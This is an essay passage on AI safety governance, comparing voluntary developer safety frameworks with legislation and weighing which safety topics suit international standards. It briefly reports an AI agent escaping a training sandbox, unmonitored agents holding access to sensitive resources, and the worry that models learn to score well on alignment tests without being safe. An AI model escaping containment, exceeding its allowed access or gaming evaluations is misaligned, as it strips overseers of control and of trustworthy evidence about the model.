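Developers can act on a risk months or years before a legislature does. Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, about two years before the EU's code and SB 53. Drafters could therefore borrow from practices that companies had already tried instead of inventing much of the content.

Some developers have also accepted real disadvantages. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. No law required the pause, and according to Constantin, Altman and Brockman said it came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic disclosed some embarrassing failures in its August risk report, including, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.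 Pachocki and Kaplan gave their competitors useful information by publishing their loss curves.

These actions reduced risk, or at least made it easier to see, in every country at once, but they depended on the judgment of a few executives. Altman and Brockman themselves argue that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers do not fall behind, which is hard to reconcile with relying on each developer's goodwill.

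### Which safety topics are ready for a standard

Binding law would not remove the need for shared tests. A European regulator, a Californian prosecutor and a treaty inspector would all need a way to test whether a model is dangerous, ideally using the same method.

Nobody yet has a reliable method for assessing some of the worst risks. Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra worries that people are discussing auditing and verification before the science can support them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting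 harder to measure. A standard that locked in today's tests could create the illusion of safety that Mueller and Yoo warn about.

Drawing on interviews with 50 standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi suggest that traditional bodies such as ISO should write standards on "trailing-edge" topics, where practice is well established, and concentrate on processes and management. Faster institutions like MLCommons and the government AI safety institutes should handle "leading-edge" topics, such as methods for testing the newest models. Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in language models, so applying their advice to catastrophic risk takes some extrapolation. People disagree less about the goal in that area, since almost everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, while experts dispute what fairness means. But slow standard-setting and missing methods are at least as severe a problem for catastrophic risk as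 for bias.

Under that division, an international standard could already cover who inside a company is responsible for risk, how the company records decisions, how staff report incidents and how it protects model weights. Other industries have long experience with all of these. The standard could also require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release and to let an independent evaluator repeat the tests. It would not need to specify the tests, because a safety institute could publish them separately and replace them when they stopped working.

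Developers would need some reason to adopt the result. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed said that adoption of international AI standards was generally low, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception, and that OpenAI and several other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the committees. ISO standards also take 18 to 36 months to write. A committee that began work on a test of dangerous capabilities in December 2026 would finish between June 2028 and December 2029. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models the test was designed for.
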